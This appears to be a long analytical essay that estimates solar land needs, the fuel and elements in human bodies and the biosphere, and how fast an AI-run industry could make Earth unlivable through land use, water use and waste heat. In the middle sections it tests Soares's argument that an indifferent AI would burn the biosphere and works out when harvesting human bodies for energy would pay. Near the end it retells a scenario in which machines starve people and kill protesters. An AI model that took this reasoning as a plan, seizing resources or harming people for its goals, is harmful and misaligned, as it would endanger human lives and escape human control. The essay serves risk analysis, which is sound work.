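19 × 10^12 / (184 × 0.20) ≈ 5.2 × 10^11 m², or 520,000 km²

This is slightly more than the area of Spain. In a sunny desert that averages 250 watts per square metre, 380,000 km² would be enough, about the area of Japan.

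A solar farm takes up more ground than its panels do, because rows need gaps between them so that they don't shade each other. Dust, heat and wiring also reduce the output. If panels cover 40 percent of the site and 15 percent of the electricity is lost, the farms need

520,000 / (0.40 × 0.85) ≈ 1.5 million km²

People have already built on about that much land. The same area would cover nearly a tenth of the world's cropland, or a tenth of its barren and rocky land.

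An economy that ran on solar electricity wouldn't need all 19 TW, however. Evans and Nam describe the assumption that it would as the "primary energy fallacy". Much of the energy in petrol leaves a car as hot exhaust, and an electric car doesn't have to replace that part. If solar power had to supply only the useful third, about 6.3 TW, the areas would shrink in proportion:

| Power supplied | Average sunlight (W/m²) | Panels (km²) | Whole solar farms (km²) |
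|---|---|---|---|
| 19 TW | 184 | 520,000 | 1,500,000 |
| 19 TW | 250 | 380,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 6.3 TW | 184 | 170,000 | 500,000 |
| 6.3 TW | 250 | 130,000 | 370,000 |

The power required probably lies between the two power levels. Batteries, power lines and motors lose energy, so 6.3 TW of solar output would deliver less than 6.3 TW of useful power. Heat pumps have the opposite effect, since they deliver more energy as heat than they use as electricity.

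These sums use average power, but manufacturers rate panels by their output in full midday sun, at 1,000 watts per square metre. Confusing the two makes solar power look several times larger than it is. The IEA counted 605 gigawatts of new solar capacity in 2025. Solar output rose by 600 terawatt-hours that year, an average of 68 gigawatts, or about a ninth of the new capacity. Many of the new panels worked for only part of the year, which somewhat exaggerates the gap. All the world's solar panels generated nearly 2,700 terawatt-hours, an average of 0.31 TW, so supplying 19 TW would take about 60 times as much solar output.

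### Why the rest of the sunlight is not spare

The 19 TW that people use equals one part in 9,000 of the sunlight, but it includes only the energy that passes through the economy. People also depend on sunlight that no energy agency counts, so the rest is not all unused.

About half of the sunlight that the surface absorbs goes into evaporating water. This takes 82 watts per square metre, or about 42,000 TW in total, which is about 2,200 times human energy use. The vapour falls as enough rain and snow to cover the planet about a metre deep each year. Much of the rain on farmland evaporated from the sea, so even sunlight that falls far from any field helps to grow food.

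Crops need far more light than they store. The unfertilised hectare of wheat from the HANPP example produces 5.1 tonnes of carbon a year, which holds about 2 × 10^11 joules. At the average for land, the same hectare receives 5.8 × 10^13 joules of sunlight:

2 × 10^11 / 5.8 × 10^13 ≈ 0.3%

The wheat would die if solar panels took the other 99.7 percent of the sunlight, even though that share could be counted as unused. Some crops tolerate partial shade under raised panels, so food production doesn't always fall in proportion to the area covered. Panels in a desert would cause almost no loss of food. The effect on people therefore depends much more on where a machine collects sunlight than on what share of the total it collects.

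Sunlight intercepted in space is a different case, because the whole planet loses it. In climate models, dimming the Sun by about 2 percent cancels the roughly 3°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A swarm of collectors that took 1 percent of Earth's sunlight would receive about 1,700 TW, 90 times what people use. On that basis, if it sent none of the energy to Earth, it would cool the planet by roughly 1.5°C. Taking 4 percent would cool the planet by about 6°C, roughly the difference between the last ice age and the climate in which people developed farming.

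## How much fuel and raw material human bodies and other living things contain

Fat, protein and wood release energy when they burn, so living things are a stock of fuel. They also contain elements that people mine. Multiplying the mass of living things by the energy or the amount of an element in each kilogram gives the size of either stock. Its value depends on how that amount compares with what industry already gets elsewhere.

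### The energy in all human bodies

The most complete figure for the energy in a human body comes from archaeology. Cole (2017), in *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic*, wanted to know whether prehistoric people ate one another mainly for food. Cole took chemical analyses of four men that other researchers had published in the 1940s and 1950s, then counted 9 kilocalories for each gram of fat and 4 for each gram of protein. The average man in the sample weighed 66 kilograms and contained 143,771 kilocalories:

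143,771 × 4,184 J ≈ 6.0 × 10^8 J

6.0 × 10^8 / 66 ≈ 9.1 × 10^6 J per kilogram

Applying that to the 0.43 Gt of human bodies gives

4.3 × 10^11 kg × 9.1 × 10^6 J/kg ≈ 3.9 × 10^18 J, or 3.9 EJ

The world uses about 1.64 EJ of energy a day, based on the Energy Institute's total for 2025, so all human bodies together hold about 2.4 days' worth. Sunlight delivers as much energy as those bodies hold to the top of the atmosphere in 23 seconds and to the land in 2.4 minutes.

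Four men are a small sample, and the result depends heavily on how fat they were. Fatty tissue made up 13 percent of their weight but held 35 percent of their energy. A population with 10 percent body fat would hold about 2.8 EJ, and one with 30 percent would hold about 5.9 EJ. Women usually have more body fat than men, so the true figure may be somewhat above 3.9 EJ. Even 6 EJ is less energy than the world uses in four days.

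Cole writes "calories" for kilocalories, as nutritionists do, so a reader who takes the word literally gets an answer a thousand times too small. Garn and Block's older estimate of 18,000 kilocalories in a 50-kilogram man is too low to use here because it includes only the protein in his muscles. Scaled up to all of humanity, it gives just 0.65 EJ.

The third problem is that Cole meant to estimate children's totals by scaling the adult total by body weight, but calculated the figure for a child of four to seven from the adolescent total and the figure for an infant from the juvenile total. Scaling from the adult gives the child about 43,200 kilocalories instead of 33,000, and the infant 29,400 instead of 12,800. Multiplying the adult's energy per kilogram by the mass of all people, as above, avoids this problem.

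### What is left after collection and drying

With the mix of fat and protein that fits Cole's total, burning the body of an average 54-kilogram person would release 570 million joules (MJ), about 15 percent more energy than eating it would provide. Burning protein completely releases about 5.65 kilocalories per gram, but the dietary factor is only 4 because people excrete part of the energy in protein.

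Bodies are also about 65 percent water, which has to evaporate before the rest will burn well. Heating and evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.6 MJ, so drying the body uses about 90 MJ.

For transport, Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that motor vehicles use about 30 joules to move each kilogram of passenger one metre. Suppose a vehicle drives 20 kilometres to fetch each body and 20 kilometres back:

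54 kg × 40,000 m × 30 J ≈ 6.5 × 10^7 J, or 65 MJ

| One average body | MJ |
|---|---|
| Heat from burning fat and protein | 570 |
| Drying | −90 |
| Transport | −65 |
| **Net heat** | **415** |
| Electricity, if a power station converts 35 percent | 145 |

Burning the bodies of everyone alive would yield about 3.3 EJ of net heat, equal to two days of world energy use. Fetching each body by vehicle from about 150 kilometres away would use as much energy as burning it would yield.

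One body would yield 40 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A square metre of solar panel on average land produces 3.2 MJ (0.9 kilowatt-hours) a day, so it would produce the same amount in about six weeks and continue producing electricity for decades.

Cole argues that hunting other people for food would rarely have been worthwhile, because they could fight back, run away or outwit their pursuers, while one large animal gave far more meat. The muscle of a 300-kilogram cow holds 11 times as much energy as the muscle of a man, and a mammoth's holds 111 times as much. Cole concludes that the motives for cannibalism were probably more social than nutritional.

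A machine that needed fuel would have better sources than human bodies. Domesticated mammals weigh more in total than people do, and farmers already keep many of them in pens. The world's coal supply was 166 EJ in 2025, so every eight or nine days coal provides as much energy as all human bodies contain. Coal is also dry and already goes to power stations.

Human bodies hold about 3.9 EJ of energy, only about eight weeks' worth of what people burn from food. The plants that people harvest supply about 13 TW, which amounts to 3.9 EJ every three and a half days, and more grow the next year.

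### The elements in human bodies

By weight, an adult is about 1 percent phosphorus and 1.4 percent calcium, both mostly in the bones, and about 0.006 percent iron, mostly in the blood. All human bodies together contain 0.065 Gt of carbon.

Industry statistics seldom report pure elements, so most of them need a conversion before the comparison. The examples here come from a yearly estimate of carbon emissions and from the mineral summaries of the US Geological Survey:

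- **Carbon.** CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) gives a projection of 38.2 Gt of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels this year. Dividing by 3.67 gives 10.4 Gt of carbon.
- **Phosphorus.** Jasinski (2026), in *Phosphate Rock*, puts the world's production capacity at 63.7 million tonnes of phosphorus pentoxide, a compound that is 44 percent phosphorus. That makes 28 million tonnes of the element.
- **Calcium.** MacGregor (2026), in *Lime*, reports 420 million tonnes of lime in 2025. If all of it was quicklime, which is 71 percent calcium, it contained 300 million tonnes.
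- **Iron.** Tuck (2026), in *Iron Ore*, gives the iron content directly, at 1.6 Gt out of 2.6 Gt of ore.

| Element | In all human bodies (tonnes) | World industry (tonnes a year) | Time industry takes to match it | Bodies as a share of the crust's supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 65 million | 10,400 million | 2.3 days | 1 part in 8 × 10^7 |
| Phosphorus | 4.3 million | 28 million | 8 weeks | 1 part in 7 × 10^9 |
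| Calcium | 6 million | 300 million | 1 week | 1 part in 2 × 10^11 |
| Iron | 26,000 | 1,600 million | 9 minutes | 1 part in 6 × 10^13 |

The last column uses the composition of continental rock for the whole crust, so its figures are accurate only to within a factor of a few. The carbon figure is even less certain, because one published estimate of carbon's concentration in the crust is about 19 times the one used here.

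Tuck (2026), in *Iron and Steel*, reports that industry produces 1.3 Gt of pig iron, the crude metal from a blast furnace, each year. At that rate, industry could match the iron in human bodies in about ten minutes, close to the earlier estimate of nine.

The phosphorus figure is less certain, because it is based on capacity rather than output. Fertilisers used in 2025 contained about 21 million tonnes of phosphorus, and human bodies hold 11 weeks' worth at that rate. Estimates of the phosphorus in an adult also vary, from about 0.6 to 1.1 percent of body weight. Dividing the phosphorus in bodies by the 250 million tonnes of rock that miners produced gives six days, which is wrong because only about a ninth of the rock is phosphorus.

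Human bodies look more valuable as a source of phosphorus than of any other element in the table, but their phosphorus is still worth little. Jasinski puts reserves at 73 Gt of phosphate rock, which would contain nearly 2,000 times as much phosphorus as all human bodies. A 54-kilogram person contains as much phosphorus as 5 kilograms of phosphate rock, which sells for about 50 cents at an American mine.

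### Why concentration matters more than mining rates

Mining rates are a poor guide when people have little use for an element. An adult contains about 0.7 grams of rubidium, a soft metal with few uses, and all human bodies together hold about 4,200 tonnes. By one count, the world extracts about 2 tonnes a year, so by the method in the table, human bodies hold about 2,000 years' worth.

Average rock contains 90 grams of rubidium per tonne and human bodies contain about 10, so ordinary rock would be a better source for a machine that needed rubidium. Concentration is a better guide than current production to how hard it would be to get more of an element, because production reflects how much of it people want.

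| Element | Human body | Average continental crust | Usual source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 15% | 0.02% | Coal, about 70% |
| Phosphorus | 1% | 0.1% | Phosphate rock, 11% |
| Calcium | 1.4% | 4% | Limestone, up to 40% |
| Iron | 0.006% | 6% | Iron ore, about 60% |

Ordinary rock contains three times as much calcium by weight as a human body, and over 900 times as much iron. Bodies are richer than rock in carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, phosphorus, sulphur and chlorine, but each of these has a large and more convenient source. Nitrogen makes up three-quarters of the air by weight, and the sea contains large amounts of hydrogen and chlorine. Carbon dioxide in the air, at the 428 parts per million that CSIRO reports for 2026, contains about 910 Gt of carbon, which is 14,000 times as much as human bodies hold and nearly twice as much as all living things hold.

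Human bodies also hold little precious metal. An adult contains about 0.2 milligrams of gold, so all human bodies together hold a little over a tonne. Mines worldwide produce that much in about three and a half hours.

### The energy in all life

All living things have a dry mass of about 1,100 Gt. Most of this is plant matter, which releases about 18 MJ per kilogram when it burns:

1.1 × 10^15 kg × 1.8 × 10^7 J/kg ≈ 2.0 × 10^22 J, or 20,000 EJ

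The energy in all living things would supply the world economy for 33 years at 600 EJ a year, and is about 5,000 times the energy in human bodies. The older estimate of 550 Gt C for all life, multiplied by the 39 MJ that plant matter releases per kilogram of carbon, gives 36 years, so uncertainty about the mass of deep microbes makes little difference.

Much of this energy would be hard to collect. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that about 320 Gt C of the world's biomass is above ground, and the rest is mostly roots and microbes in soil or deep rock. Burning only the part above ground would yield about 12,500 EJ, or 21 years of world energy use. Fresh plants are also about half water, and evaporating it with fuel would use roughly a seventh of the energy the plants yield. Sun and wind can dry felled wood without fuel, but that takes months.

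Fossil fuels are the obvious alternative. Proved reserves, meaning deposits that companies can extract profitably with today's methods, are roughly 1.7 trillion barrels of oil, 190 trillion cubic metres of gas and 1.1 trillion tonnes of coal:

| Fuel | Amount | Energy per unit | Total (EJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 1.7 × 10^12 barrels | 6.1 × 10^9 J | 10,000 |
| Gas | 1.9 × 10^14 m³ | 3.6 × 10^7 J | 7,000 |
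| Coal | 1.1 × 10^12 tonnes | 2.2 × 10^10 J | 24,000 |
| **All three** | | | **41,000** |
| All living things | 1.1 × 10^12 tonnes, dry | 1.8 × 10^10 J | 20,000 |

Living things hold about half as much energy as proved fossil fuel reserves, and their dry mass is about the same as that of the coal in those reserves. The coal lies in thick seams, while living matter is spread over the whole planet, at an average of a few kilograms per square metre of land.

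The biosphere is a larger source of raw material than human bodies, but still a modest one. The amounts in the next table are the dry mass of the world's plants, 1,000 Gt, multiplied by typical concentrations of each element. The figures for phosphorus, calcium and iron are rough, because leaves can contain several times as much of these elements as wood.

| Element | Assumed share of dry plant matter | In all plants (Gt) | Time industry takes to match it |
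|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 45% | 450 | 43 years |
| Phosphorus | 0.05% | 0.5 | 18 years |
| Calcium | 0.5% | 5 | 17 years |
| Iron | 0.01% | 0.1 | 3 weeks |

Human bodies hold only about 0.02 percent as much energy as all plants but nearly 1 percent as much phosphorus, because bone is rich in phosphorus and wood has very little.

### Testing Soares's estimate

In 2023 Nate Soares used the energy in living things to argue that an indifferent AI would not leave the biosphere alone. He recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on it in a day, but said he hadn't redone the calculation in years.

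The land holds about 470 Gt C of living matter. Spread over 149 million km², this is 3.2 kilograms of carbon per square metre, and at 39 MJ per kilogram of carbon it holds

3.15 × 39 ≈ 123 MJ per square metre

The same square metre receives an average of 15.9 MJ of sunlight a day, so its living matter holds as much energy as the Sun delivers in

123 / 15.9 ≈ 7.7 days

Leaving out the land under ice raises the answer to 8.9 days, so Soares's figure of ten days is slightly high but close enough for his argument. The round figure of 100 MJ that he used with Benson-Tilsen is a little too low.

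The average hides large differences between places:

| Where | Carbon in living things (kg per m²) | Energy (MJ per m²) | Days of sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense tropical forest | about 20 | 780 | 49 |
| Ice-free land | 3.6 | 141 | 9 |
| All land | 3.2 | 123 | 8 |
| Cropland | 0.6 | 24 | 1.5 |
| Whole Earth | 1.0 | 38 | 2.4 |
| Ocean | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.04 (one hour) |

(The forest row uses the average sunlight for land. Cropland is an average over the year, since a field holds far more before harvest than after it.)

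Neither a power station nor a solar panel turns all the energy it receives into electricity, so it is fairer to compare how much electricity each would produce. A power station that converts 35 percent of the heat would get 43 MJ of electricity from burning the living matter on an average square metre of land, ignoring the energy used for drying and transport. A solar panel covering the same area and converting 20 percent of the sunlight would take about two weeks to produce as much. Soares's figure of ten days falls between the times calculated for raw energy and for electricity.

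### Whether the energy would make an AI faster

Sunlight brings 47 times as much energy to the land every year as burning the whole biosphere would release once. An AI that planned to run for centuries would therefore get far more energy from collecting sunlight on that land than from burning the plants there.

An AI can take both sunlight and the fuel in plants, so the availability of solar energy doesn't protect the plants. Anyone who builds a solar farm in a forest has to clear the trees first, which is already part of the work of collecting them as fuel. Soares argues that the extra energy would let the AI carry out its plans sooner. In his most ambitious example, it launches probes earlier and reaches galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise have carried out of range.

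The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that the gain in speed from burning the biosphere is negligible. He compared it with the time an AI would save by letting its industry ruin the climate, which he guessed was more like a month than a year. Soares answered that he had meant only an AI with no concern for people at all, which would take the fuel for any net gain, however small.

A simple calculation puts a limit on the gain. If energy is what holds an industry back, a stock of fuel can't bring its plans forward by more than the time for which the fuel could run it. The limit therefore shrinks as the industry grows:

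| Size of industry | Power (TW) | All human bodies would run it for | All living things would run it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world's data centres in 2025 | 0.09 | 16 months | 7,000 years |
| The human economy today | 19 | 2.4 days | 33 years |
| 100 times today's economy | 1,900 | 34 minutes | 4 months |
| All sunlight that reaches land | 27,400 | 2.4 minutes | 8 days |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^14 | 10 billionths of a second | 50 millionths of a second |

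Christiano's description fits human bodies. Using them as fuel could save an industry a month only if it used less than about 1.5 TW, a twelfth of the power people use now.

The biosphere as a whole contains enough energy to run any industry smaller than about 7,700 TW, or 400 times today's energy use, for more than a month. In theory, then, burning the biosphere early could save more time than ignoring the climate would, so the energy content alone doesn't support his argument.

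A young industry would probably be short of machines rather than fuel. Burning the whole biosphere in a month would take furnaces totalling 7,700 TW, while the world now burns coal, oil and gas at about 16 TW. An AI would have to build nearly 500 times as many furnaces and transport the fields and forests to them. Long before it had finished, it could burn coal and gas in existing power stations. Christiano is therefore probably right that the time saved would be small, although the reason is the shortage of equipment and the availability of fossil fuels, not a lack of energy in living things.

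His argument is also weaker if several AIs are competing. Christiano points out that a few days' lead gains almost nothing for a society as a whole but could win one competitor a much larger share of the resources. An AI in that position might strip a forest beside its power station for a small advantage. Even then, human bodies would be a poor choice, since the same trucks could bring wood or coal.

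### What would make bodies worth taking

Whether an AI would gain by collecting human bodies for energy depends on how much effort it takes to reach them. The net yield of 415 MJ per body is small but positive, so an indifferent AI with idle machines nearby would gain by collecting it. Today's machines are rarely idle because they are needed for more valuable work. If an AI had machines so easy to make and so numerous that one was always within reach of any scrap of organic matter, it would give up almost nothing by collecting that matter.

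A very small and isolated system could also value bodies more highly. An AI with access to only 1 megawatt, enough for a small data centre, could in principle double its supply for a day by burning about 600 bodies:

10^6 W × 86,400 s = 8.6 × 10^10 J of electricity

8.6 × 10^10 / 1.45 × 10^8 ≈ 600

The system would also have to be cut off from the grid and from any supply of diesel, wood or coal. A system that weak would have trouble overpowering the 600 people it would need each day.

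Human bodies would be a useful source of a scarce element if some technology needed it and bodies contained it at a higher concentration than any convenient ore, seawater or air. None of the elements discussed here is that concentrated in bodies. A technology might instead need complicated molecules, and counting atoms leaves out their value. Protein, for example, makes up about 16 percent of human body weight, or 70 million tonnes across all people, but a year's soybean harvest contains about twice as much.

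## When growing industry would make Earth unlivable for people

An industry run by AI would probably grow out of today's data centres, which are still small. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that they used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 0.055 TW on average, up 17 percent from 2024. Evans and Nam report a higher figure from the Energy Institute of 0.09 TW, up about 20 percent. At 17 percent growth, the lower figure would reach the higher one in about three years, so the disagreement makes little difference over a longer period.

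The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026) puts world electricity consumption in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours. Data centres used between 1.7 and 2.8 percent of that, depending on the estimate.

Data centres take up very little land. The research organisation Epoch AI used satellite images to measure OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at about 3.5 km² and the Colossus site at about 0.39 km². Abilene is designed for about 1.2 gigawatts, or 340 watts per square metre of site. At that density, all the world's data centres would fit into 160 to 260 km². Older ones are less compact, but even ten times the higher figure would be 0.002 percent of ice-free land. Many of the large American sites stand on former farmland or desert, according to CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says* (2026).

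Supplying the power takes much more land. With average sunlight, a solar farm like those in the 19 TW example yields about 12.5 watts per square metre of ground. Running all data centres on solar power would take about 7,200 km² of solar farms, some 27 times the area the data centres themselves would need at Abilene's density.

### How many doublings would cover the farmland

Multiplying each area by 12.5 watts per square metre gives the power that solar farms on it could supply. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of that power divided by the starting power. For cropland and data centres:

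16 × 10^12 m² × 12.5 W/m² = 200 TW

log₂(200 / 0.09) ≈ 11.1

| Land under solar farms | Area (million km²) | Power (TW) | Doublings from today's data centres (0.09 TW) | Doublings from today's whole economy (19 TW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cropland | 16 | 200 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| All cropland and pasture | 48 | 600 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| All ice-free land | 130 | 1,600 | 14.1 | 6.4 |

Once solar farms covered an area equal to all cropland, three more doublings would take them over all the ice-free land on Earth. People would be in trouble well before the farms matched cropland in area, because two doublings earlier the farms would already cover a quarter as much land.

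Building in deserts first would delay this only briefly. Barren and rocky land covers about as much area as cropland, so an industry that filled it before using any cropland would need the same area again one doubling later. Doubling the efficiency of solar panels would also delay it by only one doubling.

### How waste heat warms the planet

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A power station loses some through its cooling towers, and the rest turns into heat in motors, brakes, lamps and chips. More efficient machines reduce the total heat only if people don't use the energy saved to run more of them.

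Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, asked how long a planet could stay habitable if its inhabitants kept using more energy. The calculation rests on a balance between the heat a planet takes in and the heat it sends to space. If machines add heat, the surface warms until it sends out that much more:

warming = added heat per square metre / extra heat sent to space per degree of warming

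A warm surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. With Earth's average temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C) and 238 watts per square metre of absorbed sunlight, Balbi and Lingam's formula becomes

warming = 288 × [(1 + Q / 238)^(1/4) − 1]

where Q is the added heat in watts per square metre. For small amounts, this is the same as dividing Q by 3.3.

The formula leaves out feedbacks, which are changes that warming causes and that then alter the warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. The IPCC's 2021 assessment estimates that with feedbacks the Earth sends out only about 1.16 more watts per square metre for each degree of warming, with a likely range of 0.78 to 1.54. A given amount of added heat therefore causes more warming than the formula gives.

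Today's 19 TW, spread over the Earth's 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, comes to 0.037 watts per square metre.

| Energy use | Added heat (W/m²) | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's 19 TW | 0.037 | 0.01°C | 0.03°C |
| 100 times today's | 3.7 | 1.1°C | 3.2°C |
| 1,000 times today's | 37 | 11°C | 32°C |

Waste heat has almost no effect on the world's climate today. Balbi and Lingam cite an estimate that the greenhouse gases people have added heat the Earth by 2.7 watts per square metre, about 70 times as much as waste heat does. At 100 times today's energy use, waste heat would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The last figure in the table is much less reliable than the others, because climate feedbacks would change in a climate so different from today's.

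Balbi and Lingam checked their formula against climate simulations by Mark Flanner. For 1.2 watts per square metre over the United States and western Europe, the formula gives 0.36°C of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. They consider this good agreement, but it is a weak test of the formula for the whole planet, because wind carries heat away from a warm region and so offsets some of the effect of feedbacks there. A planet that is warm all over can lose heat only to space. They say the formula probably underestimates the warming, so the column with feedbacks is the better guide.

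### Why solar power adds less heat than fission or fusion

All the energy that fission and fusion reactors release is new heat, because uranium in the ground and hydrogen in the sea don't warm Earth until people use them as fuel. A reactor that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds three joules of heat for every joule of electricity, two at the plant and one from the machines that use the electricity.

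Most of the sunlight that hits a solar panel would have warmed the Earth anyway. The panel sends some of that energy along a wire, and it becomes heat in a data centre instead of on the ground under the panel. The only new heat comes from light that the darker panel absorbs and the bare ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam compare a perfectly black panel with a planet that reflects 30 percent of its sunlight, and so estimate the extra heat at 30 percent of the power collected.

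That figure assumes the panel turns all the light it absorbs into useful power, which Balbi and Lingam say is unrealistic. It also uses the reflectivity of the whole planet, clouds included. For a real panel, the relevant comparison is with the ground it covers. Suppose the panel reflects 10 percent of the light and turns 20 percent into electricity:

| Source of electricity | New heat per joule of electricity |
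|---|---|
| Fission, or fusion with similar turbines | about 3 J |
| Solar panels on pale desert (reflects 35%) | 1.25 J |
| Solar panels on cropland (reflects 20%) | 0.5 J |
| Solar panels in place of dark forest (reflects 12%) | 0.1 J |

Solar power adds less heat than fission or fusion, but the amount is not always small. Panels add the most heat in pale deserts, where they do the least harm to the food supply.

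Solar-powered industry would run out of land before it overheated the planet. Solar farms on all ice-free land would supply about 1,600 TW and add 800 to 2,000 TW of heat, which would warm the planet by 1.4 to 3.4°C, including feedbacks. Generating the same electricity in reactors would add about 4,900 TW of heat and warm it by about 8°C.

Reactors could make the climate too hot for farming while most fields were still clear of machines. Warming Earth by 6°C would take about 3,500 TW of heat, and reactors producing that much heat would generate about 1,200 TW of electricity. Data centres that used as much power per square kilometre as the one in Abilene could use that much electricity on 3.5 million km², a little more than the area of India.

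### How much warming is too much

Balbi and Lingam take their thresholds from earlier research. In one set of models, where the loss of one species can cause the loss of others that depend on it, rapid warming of about 6°C was enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber found that warming of about 12°C would make large parts of Earth too hot for people and most other mammals.

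The 12°C figure comes from the way bodies cool themselves. Sweat removes heat only if it evaporates, and it evaporates slowly in humid air. Scientists measure the combined effect of heat and humidity with a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, which gives the wet-bulb temperature. Sherwood and Huber assumed that people die after some hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, even if they rest in the shade and have plenty of water. Later experiments at Pennsylvania State University found that young, healthy adults began to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C in humid air, so 12°C is probably too generous a limit.

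At an average surface temperature of about 57°C, 42°C above today's, so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet would steadily lose its water to space. Climate scientists call this a moist greenhouse.

| Warming | Effect | Power needed without feedbacks | Power needed with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Collapse of many ecosystems | 10,400 TW (550 times today's) | 3,500 TW (190 times) |
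| 12°C | Deadly heat over large parts of the Earth | 21,500 TW (1,100 times) | 7,100 TW (370 times) |
| 42°C | The planet loses its water to space | 88,000 TW (4,600 times) | too far outside the formula's range |

Machines would not be in danger at temperatures that kill people. Computer chips already run at 60 to 90°C, and a world 12°C warmer would only make them somewhat harder to cool. An AI indifferent to people would therefore have little reason of its own to stop expanding industry when Earth became that hot.

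### "Boiling the oceans"

People who worry about AI sometimes talk of it boiling the oceans, and the energy required is easy to work out. The ocean weighs about 1.4 × 10^21 kilograms, and evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.5 million joules:

1.4 × 10^21 × 2.5 × 10^6 = 3.5 × 10^27 J

Today's economy would need 5.8 million years to release that much heat. An economy 1,000 times larger would need 5,800 years, even if none of the heat escaped to space. Proved reserves of oil, gas and coal hold about 1/85,000 of the energy required. Fusion could supply it, because fusing all the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in seawater would release roughly 10^31 joules.

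Continued growth would greatly shorten the time. If energy use doubled every year from today's 19 TW, the total released would pass 3.5 × 10^27 joules after 22 years, or after nearly 590 years at 2 percent annual growth. The true times would be longer, because a planet that hot would radiate most of the heat to space.

The phrase is misleading as a description of how people would die. If the industry doubled every year, it would reach the power needed for 12°C of warming more than a decade before it could have evaporated the sea.

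### Changes to air, water and sunlight

An industry that burned fossil fuels would change the air long before its waste heat mattered, but limited fuel would keep it from growing very large. At 100 times today's energy use, proved reserves would last about eight months. Burning them all would release about 3,400 Gt of carbon dioxide. The IPCC estimates 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 Gt, so this would add about 1.5°C to the warming so far, which is dangerous but well short of 6°C. People would not suffocate, because burning the reserves would use up only about 0.3 percent of the oxygen in the air.

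Fresh water could run short sooner. Evaporating water is a cheap way to cool machinery, and removing one terawatt of heat this way uses about 13 cubic kilometres of water a year. Farms withdraw roughly 2,900 cubic kilometres a year:

2,900 / 13 ≈ 220 TW

An industry about 12 times the size of today's economy would use as much fresh water as all the world's farms if it cooled everything by evaporation. It could cool with seawater or air instead, but inland that usually costs more, so an indifferent AI would take river water wherever that was cheaper.

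Collectors in space could dim the sunlight that reaches Earth. An industry that took 4 percent of the Sun's output evenly from all directions would cool Earth by about as much as the last ice age did, unless it left a gap for Earth's light. Growing to that size from 19 TW takes about 40 doublings, so any industry that stayed on Earth until late in its growth would already have ruined the land or the climate.

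*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, includes a story in which people die of such side effects, though nobody set out to kill everyone. Companies use language models to handle their correspondence, and humanoid robots become common assistants. Some countries give robots the legal rights of persons. Robots then take over nearly all paid work, become the main producers and buyers of goods, and outnumber human voters.

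By the time solar panels earn more than crops and famine sets in, people have neither the money nor the votes to protect the farms. In some regions, pollution that poisons people but doesn't harm machines also builds up. Some people protest violently, and machines kill them "as pests".

Critch and Tsimerman class the whole outcome as unintentional, even though the killing of the protesters is deliberate. This fits their rule, which counts a mass death as intentional if it results from an intent to kill even a few people. Here the famine results from the loss of farmland and would have happened without the killings.

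The story has no figures for land or money, but its main step is easy to test. A hectare of solar farm produces about 1,100 megawatt-hours a year, worth about $44,000 at $40 per megawatt-hour. A hectare of wheat that yields 4 tonnes earns about $800 at $200 a tonne. Solar farms have higher costs, but even today they can earn far more per hectare than wheat. Farmers still grow wheat on most of that land because buyers want only so much electricity. The story therefore depends on demand for power continuing to grow.

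Solar farms would displace all crops only if people were also too poor to keep buying food. As fields disappeared, the price of grain would rise, and at about $11,000 a tonne, a wheat field would earn as much as the solar farm. An adult can live on roughly 225 kilograms of grain a year, which would cost about $2,500 at that price. Billions of people today could not pay that much, but those who could would keep some land in crops. The outcome therefore depends as much on people losing their income, as Critch and Tsimerman describe, as on the panels.

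### Dates, and what they depend on

The next table assumes that the whole economy grows from 19 TW at the start of 2027, and that it runs on solar power in the land rows and on fission or fusion in the heat rows.

| Point reached | Multiple of today's power | At 2% growth a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms cover as much land as crops do now | 10.5 | 2146 | 2030 |
| Cooling evaporates as much fresh water as farms withdraw | 12 | 2152 | 2030 |
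| Solar farms cover an area equal to all cropland and pasture | 32 | 2201 | 2032 |
| Solar farms cover all ice-free land | 86 | 2252 | 2033 |
| Enough heat for 6°C, with feedbacks | 190 | 2291 | 2034 |
| Enough heat for 12°C, with feedbacks | 370 | 2326 | 2035 |
| Enough heat for 12°C, without feedbacks | 1,100 | 2382 | 2037 |

The number of years until power use reaches a given multiple of today's level is the natural logarithm of the multiple divided by the natural logarithm of one plus the annual growth rate. At 2 percent growth, power use would reach 12 times today's level in 2.48 / 0.0198, or about 125 years.

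The temperature would lag behind the heat because the sea takes time to warm. Heating the top 70 metres of the ocean by one degree takes about 10^23 joules, which an industry 1,000 times today's size would release in two months. If energy use doubled every year, the lag would delay warming of 6°C and 12°C by about two years, to roughly 2037 and 2038. At 2 percent growth, the deep ocean would delay them by a few decades.

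MIRI warns that fast-growing machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months, which would require even faster growth. Starting from today's power use of 19 TW and allowing for the heat the sea would absorb, the machinery would have to double every week or two.

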